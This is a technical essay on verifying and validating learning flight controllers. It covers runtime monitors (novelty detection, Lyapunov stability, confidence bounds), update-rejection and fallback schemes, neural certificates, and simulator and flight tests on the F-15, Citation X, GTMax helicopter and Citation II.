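Some hypotheses need only simple arithmetic. Software can compare an input with its permitted range, subtract successive samples to get a rate of change, or compute the smallest singular value of a recorded data matrix. In each case, though, something remains that the software can't check:

| Hypothesis | What the software can compute | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
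| Inputs stay in a stated range | Comparison with the limits | The sensor reports the true value |
| Inputs change slowly enough | Difference between samples | Nothing faster happens between samples |
| The recorded data have full rank | Smallest singular value of the record | The aircraft has not changed since the recording |
| The noise stays below N | Whether any parameter value fits all the data to within N | No sensor error imitates a different aircraft |
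| The data will stay informative | Excitation so far | All future inputs |

For the small learner, a monitor can use the noise bound to test the assumptions during flight. If y = θφ + n, the noise never exceeds N and φ is positive, then θ must lie between (y − N)/φ and (y + N)/φ. Each measurement gives such an interval, and the monitor checks whether all the intervals overlap. With N = 0.05 and φ = 1, a reading of 1.02 puts θ between 0.97 and 1.07, and a later reading of 0.41 puts it between 0.36 and 0.46. No value fits both, so either the noise exceeded 0.05 or the surface lost effectiveness, but the two readings aren't enough to tell which happened.

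A sensor error can also go undetected. Suppose the true θ is 1 and the sensor always reads 0.2 too high. As long as φ stays at 1, every reading is 1.2, which fits θ = 1.2. If the command reverses to −1, the reading becomes −0.8, which requires a θ between 0.75 and 0.85 and so contradicts the earlier readings. A monitor therefore needs informative data, just as the learner does. It can refute a noise bound but cannot confirm one, so an hour without alarms does not guarantee that the bound will hold for the next second.

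### The smallest sphere around normal flight

Liu and colleagues built monitors for the F-15's learning network, the Dynamic Cell Structure, and tested them in a simulator. A novelty detector checks the network's inputs and outputs, a stability monitor tracks its learning, and safety monitors keep unsafe gain adjustments from reaching the controller.

Because no list of failures can be complete, the design uses support vector data description, a method by Tax and Duin that needs only examples of normal operation. It finds the smallest sphere that contains all of them. For data points xᵢ, a centre a and a radius R, the problem is to

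minimise R² subject to |xᵢ − a|² ≤ R² for every i

The standard solution attaches a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each data point. The multipliers add up to 1, and the centre is the weighted average Σαᵢxᵢ. Most of them turn out to be zero. The others belong to points on the surface of the sphere, the support objects, so the software has to store only these. It accepts a new point z if

|z − Σαᵢxᵢ|² ≤ R²

Normal flight data rarely fill a sphere. A kernel function such as K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/s²) lets the boundary follow their shape. The kernel replaces the products between data points, and the test becomes

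1 − 2 Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + ΣΣ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²

Two nominal points, at 0 and 4 on a line, show the difference. The plain sphere is centred at 2, so it treats 2 as the most normal value, although no data point is near it. With the kernel and s = 1, R² is 0.5 and the left-hand side at z = 2 is 1.46, so the software flags the point. With s = 8, R² is 0.11 and the left-hand side is 0.01, so the software accepts it.

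The width s and the threshold determine what counts as novel. With s = 1, the software flags z = 0.1 even though it is close to a nominal point. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the software accept everything within about 0.32 of either point. Liu and colleagues say that such thresholds need sufficient testing in each field of use.

According to the *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025), domain-based methods are attractive because they give an explicit boundary without strong assumptions about the data's distribution. The boundary has no error rate attached, and conformal calibration could provide one only if the data are exchangeable. In *Adaptive Observation-Centric Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection*, Zhang (2006) describes the practical consequence for computer security, where detectors that learn normality from a sample often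 produce too many false alerts. The same problem arises in flight because a short sample of normal flight leaves out most normal speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres.

A larger sample takes more computing time. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) split the data and combined the partial results, which reduced the growth in computing time from n³ to n^(3/2) log n for n data points. For 800 points, the two expressions differ by a factor of a few thousand, although the real saving also depends on constants that they omit.

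### Watching the learner's error

A Lyapunov proof shows that an error measure V decreases from every state in some region. A Lyapunov monitor computes a similar measure from the current network and data at each step, and an engineer checks whether it rises. The monitor needs a different V from the one in the proof. In the small learner, the natural choice is θ̃², but computing it requires the true θ, which is unknown. The squared prediction error (y − θ̂φ)² can be computed, but without noise it is zero whenever φ is zero, however wrong θ̂ is.

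For the Dynamic Cell Structure, Liu and colleagues compare distances between points in the network with the corresponding distances in the training data. They use four functions for this comparison because the network learns both by moving its nodes and by changing the connections between them. The functions also differ in how strongly they react to different failures. To save computing time, the designers would let the monitor stay off in flight conditions that a mathematical proof already covers.

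Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems*, combine the outputs of several functions into one verdict using Murphy's rule, a way of combining evidence from different sources. Dempster's older rule multiplies degrees of belief, so if one function gives "stable" a value of zero, the combined value is zero whatever the others give. Murphy's rule averages the values before combining them. If three functions give "stable" 0.6 and a fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.45, and combining four copies of this average gives 0.31. The calculation treats the four values as independent evidence, although they all come from the same network and the same data.

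Yerramalla and colleagues are right to call stability a heuristic measure of reliability, because a low value of V shows only that the network fits its recent data, which may be wrong. The convergence proofs have the same limitation.

The monitor can also set a deadline for the network to recover. Yerramalla developed a method that predicts from the size of a disturbance how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. For example, if each cycle removes a tenth of the remaining error, reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes 44 cycles. An error that is still large after the deadline suggests that the data are still changing or that the network can't fit them, and the software can respond without knowing which.

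### An uncertainty for each output

A Lyapunov monitor suits a network that receives a new sample in every control cycle. The F-15 researchers also studied a version that learns from a buffer of stored samples. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* reports that stability monitors are not effective for this version and instead uses a validity index, which attaches a confidence value to every output of the network.

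Liu computes the index from statistics that the network collects as it adapts. In experiments with the F-15 system, the index identified regions where the network fitted poorly because data were sparse or learning was incomplete. The average error near a node can be estimated more precisely with more local data. If the errors there have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average is uncertain by about 0.05 after four independent samples and 0.005 after 400.

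NASA's confidence tool does a similar job for the direct adaptive controller of the second F-15 generation. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe it as a Bayesian method, which treats the weights as uncertain quantities and works out how uncertain the output is as a result. The controller's network adds up weighted products of its processed inputs, so its output has the form w·β(x). If P is the covariance matrix of the weights, which describes how uncertain they are and how their errors go together, the variance of the output is

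β(x)ᵀ P β(x)

This is large when the current input relies on weights that the data have not yet determined.

Gupta and colleagues tested the tool in NASA's F-15 simulator at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The confidence interval was narrow in normal flight. They then made a canard fail. When the pilot moved the stick briefly back and forth, the failure became apparent in the data and the interval widened sharply. With further stick movements, the network continued to adapt and the interval became much narrower again.

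A narrow interval can still exclude the true value. Suppose the sensor that always reads 0.2 too high also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. After 900 samples at φ = 1, a Bayesian calculation that assumes zero-mean noise gives a 95 percent interval for θ from about 1.198 to 1.202, although the true θ is 1.

The display may still be useful to the pilot, because good adaptation can hide damage. Spirkovska, Iverson and colleagues note in *Inductive Learning Approaches for Improving Pilot Awareness of Aircraft Faults* that neural flight controllers can handle various control surface faults without detectable loss of handling quality. A pilot who feels no difference may fly a manoeuvre that needs the faulty surface.

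### Two failures in a simulator

Liu and colleagues tested the novelty detector and the Lyapunov monitors on the same simulated failures. They first simulated 40 seconds of normal flight at 20 frames a second and fitted the boundary to the resulting 800 points. Each point consists of four sensor readings and three differences between identified and pre-trained derivatives. The study covered one of the system's five learning networks.

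The next two simulations each ran for 200 frames, or ten seconds, with a failure at frame 100. In one run, the left stabilator, a tail surface that pivots as a whole, jammed at +3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron lost half its surface.

| Monitor | Stabilator stuck at +3 degrees | Half the right aileron missing |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | Highest novelty values after frame 100 | Higher still, with a large share of the points outside the boundary |
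| Lyapunov monitors | Spike at frame 100, close to zero about 50 frames later | Spike at frame 100, slower return |

The Lyapunov monitors showed no large spikes before the stabilator failure. Their values were high just after it, which Liu and colleagues interpret to mean that the network had not yet adapted and its output deserved little confidence. This period lasted about 2.5 seconds. They leave it to an engineer to judge whether such a delay meets the safety requirements.

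The results show that both monitors respond to a large, sudden failure, but two failures are too few to establish how reliably they do so. A detector that misses 78 percent of failures would still catch both with probability 0.22² ≈ 0.05. Both failures also came from the same simulator as the normal data. A control surface that loosens over several minutes, or an unfamiliar but harmless manoeuvre, would have been a harder test.

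The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and the two runs contain only 200 frames before the failures. Even if none of those frames had caused an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent per frame would remain plausible, which is about 1,080 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Neighbouring frames also resemble each other, so these 200 frames are weaker evidence than 200 independent frames would be.

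Yerramalla evaluated the stability monitors with ROC curves, which plot the share of real events detected against the false-alarm rate as the detection threshold changes. When failures are rare, even a good point on such a curve can produce too many false alarms to be useful. At 20 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame means 72 false alarms an hour. If a control surface fails once in 100,000 hours, there are about seven million false alarms for every real failure.

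### Blocking the data that the controller needs

A learning flight controller is meant to adapt to unfamiliar data, so a novelty detector that keeps such data from the learner defeats its purpose. In the simulator study, many frames after the aileron failure fell outside the boundary of normal flight, yet the network could adapt only by training on those frames. If the detector had blocked them, the network would have kept its corrections for an intact aircraft.

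A controller should learn from a damaged aileron and ignore a broken sensor, but both produce unusual data, so novelty alone also can't distinguish them. Hu (2012), in *Novelty detection methods for online health monitoring*, reports this problem with turbopumps, where a one-class detector also flagged faults in the vibration sensors as novel. Unless another method recognises the sensor faults, they are mistaken for pump faults and cause false alarms.

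*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* answers the objection by considering how novel the data are and for how long. The filter keeps transients, such as a gust or a burst of noise, out of the network but lets through lasting changes, such as a broken surface. The paper reports that the detector effectively filtered out transients and detected failures in its F-15 experiments.

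Waiting for several flagged frames in a row delays learning. If gusts last up to half a second and the software receives 20 frames a second, it must wait for 11 consecutive flagged frames, or 0.55 seconds of unusual data, before it lets the network learn. If the damaged aircraft is unstable and its deviations double every 0.7 seconds, a deviation of 1 degree grows to about 1.7 degrees during the wait. The software can store the flagged samples and train the network on them afterwards, but this doesn't shorten the delay.

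The waiting time has to be longer than real disturbances, because one gust affects every frame while it lasts. If 1 percent of normal frames were flagged independently, three in a row would occur only once in a million frames, but designers can't assume that independence to justify a shorter wait.

The distance by which data falls outside the boundary is only a limited guide to how to respond. The missing aileron was a more serious failure than the stuck stabilator and lay further outside the boundary, which suggests responding faster to larger deviations. But a reading of 100 from a faulty sensor lies further outside than either, and the learner should never train on it. The paper acknowledges that software has to respond quickly to extreme changes before it is clear whether they will last, and recommends monitoring on several time scales.

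A permanent sensor offset can also be mistaken for damage if the two are distinguished only by how long the discrepancy lasts. Redundant sensors can help tell them apart. If three separate gyroscopes all show the aircraft rolling too slowly, damage is a better explanation than a fault in one gyroscope. A shared cause of error could still make all three wrong in the same way, so this check works best for damage that several independent instruments can detect.

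### Stopping the learning or rejecting an update

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop learning and keep the current weights, but those weights may already be bad. In the small learner, a single reading of 100 moves the estimate to the end of its range, so an alarm one sample later comes too late to prevent this. The software could instead restore an earlier copy of the weights, which would suit an intact aircraft with a faulty sensor but not one that has lost a surface.

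Ng and Kim, in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, check each update before the controller uses it. Their aircraft model is linear:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

The disturbance w may take any value up to a fixed size. The controller commands u = Kx, and a learning algorithm of any kind proposes new gains K at each step. With constant gains, the state stays bounded for all such disturbances if every eigenvalue of D = A + BK has magnitude below 1.

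Testing each new K in this way is not enough, because switching between stable controllers can be unstable. Ng and Kim give an example with two matrices whose eigenvalues are all 0.9:

| First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 10 |
| 10, 0.9 | 0, 0.9 |

Each is stable on its own. If the controller alternates between them, an initial disturbance grows more than a hundredfold every two steps.

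Ng and Kim therefore test the product of the last N matrices. They require its largest singular value, σmax, to be at most 1 − ε. Since σmax is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, this ensures that every disturbance has shrunk after N steps. Requiring this of each matrix alone would be too strict, since both matrices in the example can stretch a vector about tenfold in one step.

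If the software accepts new gains and then keeps them, the last N steps first include one copy of the new matrix D̂, then two, and finally N. The software checks all these cases in advance:

σmax(D̂ᵏ D(t−1) ⋯ D(t−N+k)) ≤ 1 − ε for k = 1, …, N

If any check fails, the controller keeps the old gains. Ng and Kim prove that the state then stays bounded for any learning algorithm whose gains are bounded. They also prove that the test accepts every proposal if the algorithm chooses from a finite set of stable gains, switches between them rarely enough, and N is large enough.

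With N = 150 and ε = 0.1, the test let the example controller switch only about every 140 steps, and the state stayed small. The proved bound is far weaker than that result. It multiplies the size of the disturbance by

N(1 + ψ′)ᴺ/ε

where ψ′ is a limit on the size of the matrices D. Even for ψ′ = 2, this factor exceeds 10^74. The theorem rules out unlimited growth, but engineers would need a much tighter calculation to show that the aircraft stays within its structural limits.

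Ng and Kim also simulated a Boeing 747 in cruise flight, with rudder and ailerons as controls and measurements of bank angle and roll rate. The reliability of the two sensors changed over time, and a learning algorithm estimated their noise levels to recompute the controller. Because of a rare bug in this algorithm, an update could overshoot and make an estimated variance negative, after which the design software returned gains that ignored all the measurements. The simulated aircraft went into growing oscillations without the test, but stayed stable when the software used the test to reject the faulty gains. Nobody had to foresee the bug, because the test checks the proposed controller rather than how the algorithm arrived at it.

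The test requires A and B to be known, but a control surface failure changes B. Take a single state with x(t + 1) = 1.1x(t) + bu(t) and u = −Kx, and use the test with N = 1. For an intact aircraft with b = 1, the gain K = 0.5 gives D = 0.6, which is stable. If damage reduces b to 0.1, the same gain gives D = 1.05, and deviations grow by 5 percent per step. A learner that adapts to the damage might output K = 5, which brings D back to 0.6. But the test still uses b = 1, so it computes D = −3.9 and rejects a gain that would restore stability.

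Ng and Kim suggest testing against a set of possible dynamics. In the example, K = 1.5 passes for both values of b, with D = −0.4 for the intact aircraft and 0.95 for the damaged one. The damaged aircraft is now stable but recovers slowly. With k possible models, the general test also has to check kᴺ combinations. Ng and Kim say a change of coordinates often permits a very small N, sometimes 1.

Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov assume only that at least one controller in the candidate set can stabilise the system, which is a much weaker assumption than a known model of the aircraft. They work out which properties the cost function for choosing among the candidates must have for the system to become stable eventually. But eventual stability doesn't limit how far the aircraft may stray while the software is still using a bad candidate, and an aircraft near the ground has little room to stray.

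### Handing over while recovery is possible

The third response is to replace the learning controller with a fallback controller. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified backup controller overrides unsafe actions (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*). The backup can help only if the aircraft is still in a recoverable state.

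A simple unstable aircraft shows how early the switch has to come. Let x be a deviation in degrees, and let

dx/dt = x + u

where the controls can produce any u between −10 and 10 degrees per second. At 10 degrees, full control only balances the aircraft's own tendency to diverge, and beyond that no controller can bring it back. Now suppose the learning controller pushes the wrong way at full strength until the backup takes over, τ seconds after the alarm. For the aircraft to stay below 10 degrees, the alarm must come before the deviation reaches

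20e^(−τ) − 10 degrees

That threshold is 8.1 degrees for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 2.1 degrees for a delay of 0.5 seconds. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, no threshold triggers the switch early enough. If the switch also had to wait the 0.55 seconds needed to tell gusts from failures, that wait would use up most of the margin.

Limiting the network's output leaves more time for the switch. If the learning controller can push the wrong way at no more than 2 degrees per second, the alarm can be set as high as 5.3 degrees instead of 2.1 with a half-second delay. The limit holds whatever data the network learns from, so the safety of the switch no longer depends on how badly the network has learned.

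The backup also has to work on the damaged aircraft. If the failure halves the available control, the point of no return falls from 10 degrees to 5. A backup verified only for the intact aircraft may then perform worse than a learning controller that has started to adapt. An alarm threshold low enough for the worst damage would cause more false alarms, each of which could remove the learning controller just when it is needed.

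### Checking neural certificates in operation

Henzinger and colleagues designed a monitor to raise an alarm before the aircraft or spacecraft leaves the region where recovery is possible. It uses a neural certificate, a network B trained to mark the boundary of a safe region. B must be non-negative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and the system must never move from a state where B is non-negative to one where it is negative. If these conditions hold everywhere, the system stays safe. A network trained on examples may violate them somewhere, so it needs verification.

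Checking the conditions along a flight path takes much less computation than checking them across the whole state space. If a given accuracy requires 100 grid points per dimension, a system with six dimensions needs 10^12 points, but a single path needs around 100. The future path isn't known exactly, so the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short time. This computation requires a model of the system and limits on the control inputs, but not the rule the controller uses to choose those inputs. The method therefore suits a learning controller, whose weights may change at every step.

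If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor searches between that state and the current one for a point where B is zero. B is a ReLU network, so the conditions reduce to linear inequalities within each part of the state space where the same neurons are active. The monitor checks the part containing the point it found, then the neighbouring parts where the activity of one neuron differs. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers the fail-safe response and does not withdraw its alarm later.

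If the backup needs h seconds to make the system safe and the monitor receives a state every ε seconds, the region has to cover a lookahead time of h + 2ε seconds, because each calculation may take up to ε seconds and the next result arrives only after another ε seconds. The proof that the alarm comes in time assumes that each calculation finishes within ε seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite, with a new control command every 0.1 seconds. They tried several certificates on 323 paths from random starting states. For the two small networks that had passed full verification, the monitor raised no alarm on any path. For a certificate with 16 layers of 16 neurons, which had failed full verification, the monitor found violations on 5 paths when it looked 4 seconds ahead and on 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. For a network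 with 8 layers, full verification ran for two hours without a result, while the monitor found violations during the simulated flights.

An alarm means that the certificate is wrong at some state the satellite could reach, even if the satellite would have stayed safe. A longer lookahead gives the backup more time but includes more states that the satellite would never visit. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well below the 100 available. But the proof depends on the slowest calculation, and Henzinger and colleagues note that flying near the boundary can increase the monitor's workload because it has to check many parts of the network.

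Pan and colleagues' drone applied its barrier function to every command, so it needed no separate switch to a backup. That avoids a late alarm but makes every command depend on the learned model. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor doesn't alter the controller but relies on its own model of the spacecraft. If a thruster fails and the model doesn't include the failure, the real spacecraft can leave the predicted region without an alarm. Henzinger and colleagues point out that even with a correct model, a system already close to the boundary of the safe region may leave it before the fail-safe response takes effect.

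## Simulation campaigns, flight tests and an accident

Each simulation run or test flight gives a learning controller one data sequence h, so a campaign of 36 flights samples at most 36 of the sequences in H, the set of sequences that satisfy the hypothesis of a data-dependent claim. If the controller misbehaves on a sequence in H, the theorem's logic is still sound, but the aircraft or the code must differ from what the proof assumed. If a flight produces a sequence outside H, it refutes the assumption that data in service will always satisfy the hypothesis. Good results make the hypothesis plausible for conditions like those flown, but they can't prove it.

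Simulation mainly tests the software and the reasoning, while flight also tests the model of the aircraft. In the small learner with φ = 1, γ = 1 and noise of at most 0.05, the estimation error should settle at 0.05 or less. In a simulation, engineers choose θ and generate the noise, so they can check both the assumptions and the error exactly. If the error settled at 0.2, they would look for a fault in the code. In flight they know neither θ nor the noise, but the aircraft includes everything the equations leave out.

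### A business jet in 64 simulated conditions

Engineers simulated a learning pitch-rate controller for the Cessna Citation X, a business jet, in 64 cruise conditions. Fixed-gain feedback provides basic stability. Recursive least squares, which updates a linear model after every measurement, estimates how the aircraft responds to the elevator. A neural network corrects the remaining error.

The 64 conditions covered altitudes from 5,000 to 40,000 feet and airspeeds from 170 to 330 knots. To pass, the aircraft needed Level 1 flying qualities, the best grade in the US military standard MIL-STD-1797A. The engineers judged this by the frequency and damping of the quick pitching motion that follows an elevator movement, and by the control anticipation parameter, which compares the initial pitch acceleration with the eventual change in g-load. The controller passed in every condition. Its pitch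 rate overshot by 6 to 28 percent and settled within 1.9 seconds. It also stayed stable in simulations with a tailwind gust of 40 metres per second, moderate turbulence, a noisy actuator and an elevator that had lost half its effectiveness.

The engineers also used the 64 conditions to tune the controller, so these are weaker evidence than 64 new conditions would be. They kept the aircraft's mass at 15,000 kilograms and its centre of gravity fixed. Combining the 64 conditions with five masses, five centres of gravity and ten severities of elevator damage would give 16,000. The accompanying stability proof also neglects the estimator's contribution because it assumes that the estimator's errors shrink to zero. When the data are uninformative, that assumption is the most doubtful part of the proof.

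### Replacing simulator runs with an emulator

A grid with ten levels for each of six quantities needs a million simulation runs, which would take nearly two years at a minute each. In *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, He, Lee and Davies point out that slow searches for unsafe regions also delay each new controller design. They propose an emulator, a statistical model that engineers fit to a limited number of runs and then use to predict the results of the rest.

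The emulator is Bayesian, so it also estimates how far its predictions may differ from the behaviour of the system under test. Engineers can use this estimate to choose the next simulator run. Suppose a manoeuvre is unsafe above 4 g. In one condition the emulator predicts 3.0 g with a standard deviation of 0.1 g, and in another 3.5 g with a standard deviation of 0.5 g. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the first condition is almost certain to stay below the limit, which is ten standard deviations away, but the second has a 16 percent chance of exceeding it, so the simulator should run the second.

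He and colleagues designed the emulator to represent modal behaviour, in which the system switches between distinct patterns. A learning controller might recover from damage in one run and lose control in a neighbouring one. If the largest bank angles in these runs are 5 and 85 degrees, a smooth emulator predicts 45 degrees halfway between them, although neither pattern would produce that angle. *Predicting Variable-Length Functional Outputs for Emulation of a Flight Simulator* (He, Lee and Davies, 2012) later extended the approach from single numbers to whole time histories, which can differ in length, for example because a run stops when the aircraft loses control.

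An emulator can still miss a narrow unsafe region between two runs, and it reproduces any error in the simulator. He and colleagues also warn that a pilot and a learning controller may adapt to each other in harmful ways. The Citation X simulations could not have revealed this because no pilot took part, but such interaction later became a practical concern on the F-15.

### F-15 flights in which the learning was only recorded

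NASA introduced learning on the F-15 in stages, and its output didn't reach the control surfaces in all of them:

| Flights | Software | Did learned values reach the control surfaces? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 and 2002 | Pre-trained network and controller | No learning took place, but the frozen network's output did |
| Spring 2003 | Data collection for later tests on the ground | No |
| Summer 2003 | Parameter identification and the online network | No, the software only recorded and transmitted them |
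| 2006 | Direct adaptive network | Yes, with simulated failures |

Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes the flights of summer 2003. The online network learned during flight, but the controller kept using the pre-trained network's values. According to a NASA press release published by SpaceNews, the manoeuvres included handling-quality tests, flying at the edge of the permitted envelope, and short back-and-forth inputs in pitch, roll and yaw.

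This arrangement let NASA test the learning on real data without endangering the aircraft. But it excluded the data sequences that arise when a controller acts on what it has learned.

NASA had trained the frozen network for the wrong engine nozzles and discovered the mistake only after the 1999 flights. When the project resumed in 2001, the team decided not to retrain the network, so that they could test in flight whether the learning software would find the error.

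An automatic manoeuvre lasting 15 seconds moved the control surfaces at independent frequencies, at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. This provided much better excitation than ordinary flying. The first valid estimate of the stabilator's effect on pitch arrived after about four seconds. Williams gives the average corrections to the pre-trained values from two such manoeuvres:

| Derivative | First manoeuvre | Second manoeuvre |
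|---|---|---|
| Pitching moment with angle of attack | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Pitching moment with stabilator angle | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Vertical force with angle of attack | 0.0017 | 0.0030 |
| Vertical force with stabilator angle | −0.0012 | −0.0006 |

The correction in the first row changed the pre-trained value by more than 50 percent and was nearly the same for both manoeuvres, which is good evidence that the software had found a real error. The force corrections differed between the manoeuvres by a factor of nearly two, even though every estimate had passed the validity tests. This difference mattered less because the force corrections were small compared with the pre-trained values, but it shows that passing the tests did not guarantee a repeatable estimate.

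Williams then put the corrections into a simulator. The simulated pitch response moved closer to the one measured in flight, and the control anticipation parameter improved from Level 2 to Level 1. On the Cooper-Harper scale, which pilots use to rate handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the predicted rating improved by more than two points. No pilot had flown the aircraft with the learned corrections, so these handling improvements are predictions.

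A safety monitor checked the derivatives before they reached the controller. It scaled them to values between 0 and 1, combined groups of them into checksums and compared the checksums with stored limits. A single large error or a smaller persistent one would switch the system to a lower operating mode. If the checksum were a plain sum, errors of +0.3 and −0.3 in two derivatives of the same group would cancel out, so limits on groups do not replace limits on each derivative.

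### F-15 flights with learning in the loop

In 2006, the learning network did affect the controls. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the network learned in real time while the flight control system injected failures into the aircraft. The controller had the same general design as Rysdyk and Calise's.

NASA simulated two types of failure, which Bosworth classifies by the matrix they change in the linear model dx/dt = Ax + Bu. The A-matrix failure used the canards. This F-15 needs feedback from the angle of attack to the canards to be stable in pitch, so changing the strength of that feedback makes it behave like a less stable aircraft. Suppose a pitch deviation x follows

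dx/dt = (0.5 − 1.5m)x

where m is the canard multiplier. With m = 1, the deviation decays at a rate of 1 per second. With m = 0.2, it grows at 0.2 per second.

For the B-matrix failure, the software froze one stabilator away from its normal position (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*). If each stabilator normally provides half the pitch control, a pitch command then has half its usual effect. This ratio of 0.5 satisfies Rysdyk and Calise's condition that the true effectiveness stay between zero and twice the assumed value. But the remaining stabilator also rolls the aircraft whenever the pilot commands pitch, so the network has to separate pitch and roll again.

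Pilots flew in formation at 1 g and tracked another aircraft at 3 g, with and without learning. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, and NASA aimed to improve it by one level. Learning increased the stability margins for the A-matrix failure. It brought little or no improvement for the frozen stabilator, and the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillations, which persist because the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion.

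This result is possible even with a Lyapunov proof of bounded tracking error. The proof takes the pilot's commands as given and shows that the aircraft follows them to within some error. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the commands oscillate because the pilot is reacting to the aircraft. The aircraft may follow each command within the proved bound and still be very hard to fly. To cover this case, a guarantee would need an assumption about the pilot as well as the sensors.

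The network's update rule limited the weights and had dead zones on its inputs. Like projection in the small learner, the weight limits do not ensure good handling. NASA later analysed the networks and designed an improved controller to reduce the oscillations and cope better with failures. The new controller performed significantly better in flight.

Injecting failures through software also leaves out some effects of real damage. A frozen stabilator changes the control response, but a stabilator that breaks off also changes the aircraft's weight, balance and drag. The learning software also ran on a single processor without a backup, which kept the hardware simple but added a risk that theorems about the learning could not remove.

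### A helicopter that learns from stored data

Chowdhary and Johnson flew their concurrent-learning controller on the GTMax, an unmanned helicopter based on the Yamaha RMAX. The controller applied its learned corrections throughout the flights. The flights included no injected failures, so they tested whether stored data improve tracking in an intact aircraft.

In the simulator, the helicopter made four forward steps in a row. When the network learned from current data alone, its weights rose and fell with each step and the errors stayed about the same. When it also learned from stored data, the pitch-rate error decreased after the first two steps and the weights tended towards constant values. Flight tests repeated the steps and showed a smaller benefit, which Chowdhary and Johnson describe as modest but noticeable. They point out that the manoeuvres were gentle and that the ordinary adaptive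 controller was already well tuned.

The helicopter then flew ovals at 50 feet per second. At an acceleration of 30 feet per second squared, the collective control, which changes the main rotor's lift, reached its limit in the turns, but the forward-speed error still fell on the second lap. At 20 feet per second squared, the collective stayed within its limit, and the overall error was clearly lower than in a comparison flight without stored data. In an aggressive climb and reversal of direction, stored data reduced the largest errors, but the weights did not clearly converge.

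Chowdhary and Johnson combined the separate errors into a single number, which they call a rudimentary measure. If it mixes feet per second and radians per second without scaling, a speed error of 10 ft/s counts ten thousand times as much as a rotation-rate error of 0.1 rad/s once both are squared. The measure would then show changes in speed tracking well but barely reflect changes in rotation-rate tracking.

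The software stored a new data point x when it differed enough from the last stored point xₚ:

(x − xₚ)·(x − xₚ) / (x·x) > ε

This rule is easy to compute, but it doesn't ensure that the record is informative in every direction. A helicopter that alternates between hovering and one forward speed could keep passing the test and fill its record with just two kinds of sample. Checking the record's smallest singular value would reveal this.

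The flights are weaker evidence than Chowdhary and Johnson conclude for their theorem that all errors eventually stay within a bound, because every finite recording has a largest value. A flight can contradict such a theorem only if the theorem gives a numerical bound and a time by which the error must fall below it. The comparisons with and without stored data are more informative. The paper also shows one short result from the GT Twinstar, a small foam aeroplane that used concurrent learning to control its attitude.

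### Reinforcement learning on a Citation II

The largest aircraft in the recent tests is a Cessna Citation II that Delft University of Technology operates with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. It is certified under CS-25, the European standard for large aeroplanes. Between November 2022 and December 2023, it flew with a controller that used reinforcement learning, which improves a control rule by estimating the future penalties for its actions. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests as the first of their kind on an aircraft of this class.

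The controller starts without a model of the aircraft. It estimates matrices F and G in

Δx(t + 1) = F Δx(t) + G Δu(t)

where Δx and Δu are small changes in the aircraft's state and in the control positions. It then estimates the total future cost of its control rule as a quadratic function, penalising both tracking error and large control changes. The cost of each later step counts 0.4 times as much as that of the step before, so a step five steps ahead counts for only about 1 percent.

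Old samples also quickly lose their influence on the model estimate. In pitch, each sample has 0.99593 times the weight of the next, so at 1,000 updates a second, a sample from one second ago has less than 2 percent of the weight of the newest. This lets the controller adapt quickly, but it also means the controller constantly needs informative data. The engineers provided this data by starting each trial with deliberate control movements and then adding a small sine wave to the commands.

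Before flight, the researchers tested the controller in a detailed simulation of the aircraft, then repeated the tests with the automatically generated flight code. They also planned to connect the flight hardware to a simulated aircraft, but the aircraft model wasn't available in the form they needed. In ground tests with the real aircraft, they checked the connections to the sensors and actuators.

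To make the controller robust, the engineers used a genetic algorithm to search for the combination of model errors that gave the worst tracking, then retuned the controller for that case. The search varied the effectiveness of each control surface by at most 10 percent. That range suits the uncertainty about an intact aircraft, but the results provide little evidence about an aircraft with a failed surface.

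Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft* that the controller handled only pitch or roll in each flight trial and left the other controls at their trimmed positions. The available airspace limited how long a trial could last, and the flaps and landing gear limited the airspeed. Software generated the manoeuvre commands, the pilots trimmed the aircraft and set the flaps and gear, and engineers watched the controller's data live. The papers do not describe how the pilots would override the controller or whether they ever had to.

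In the first trials, the controller learned in stages. It estimated the model for 20 seconds, trained its control rule for the next 40 and then stopped learning while the engineers assessed its tracking. Five of the first ten trials did not meet the specifications. In two of them, the estimated model parameters had the wrong sign, which made the controller command the elevator the wrong way in at least one case. The Lyapunov proof assumes that this error does not occur, but weak excitation can cause it, as it did in the small learner.

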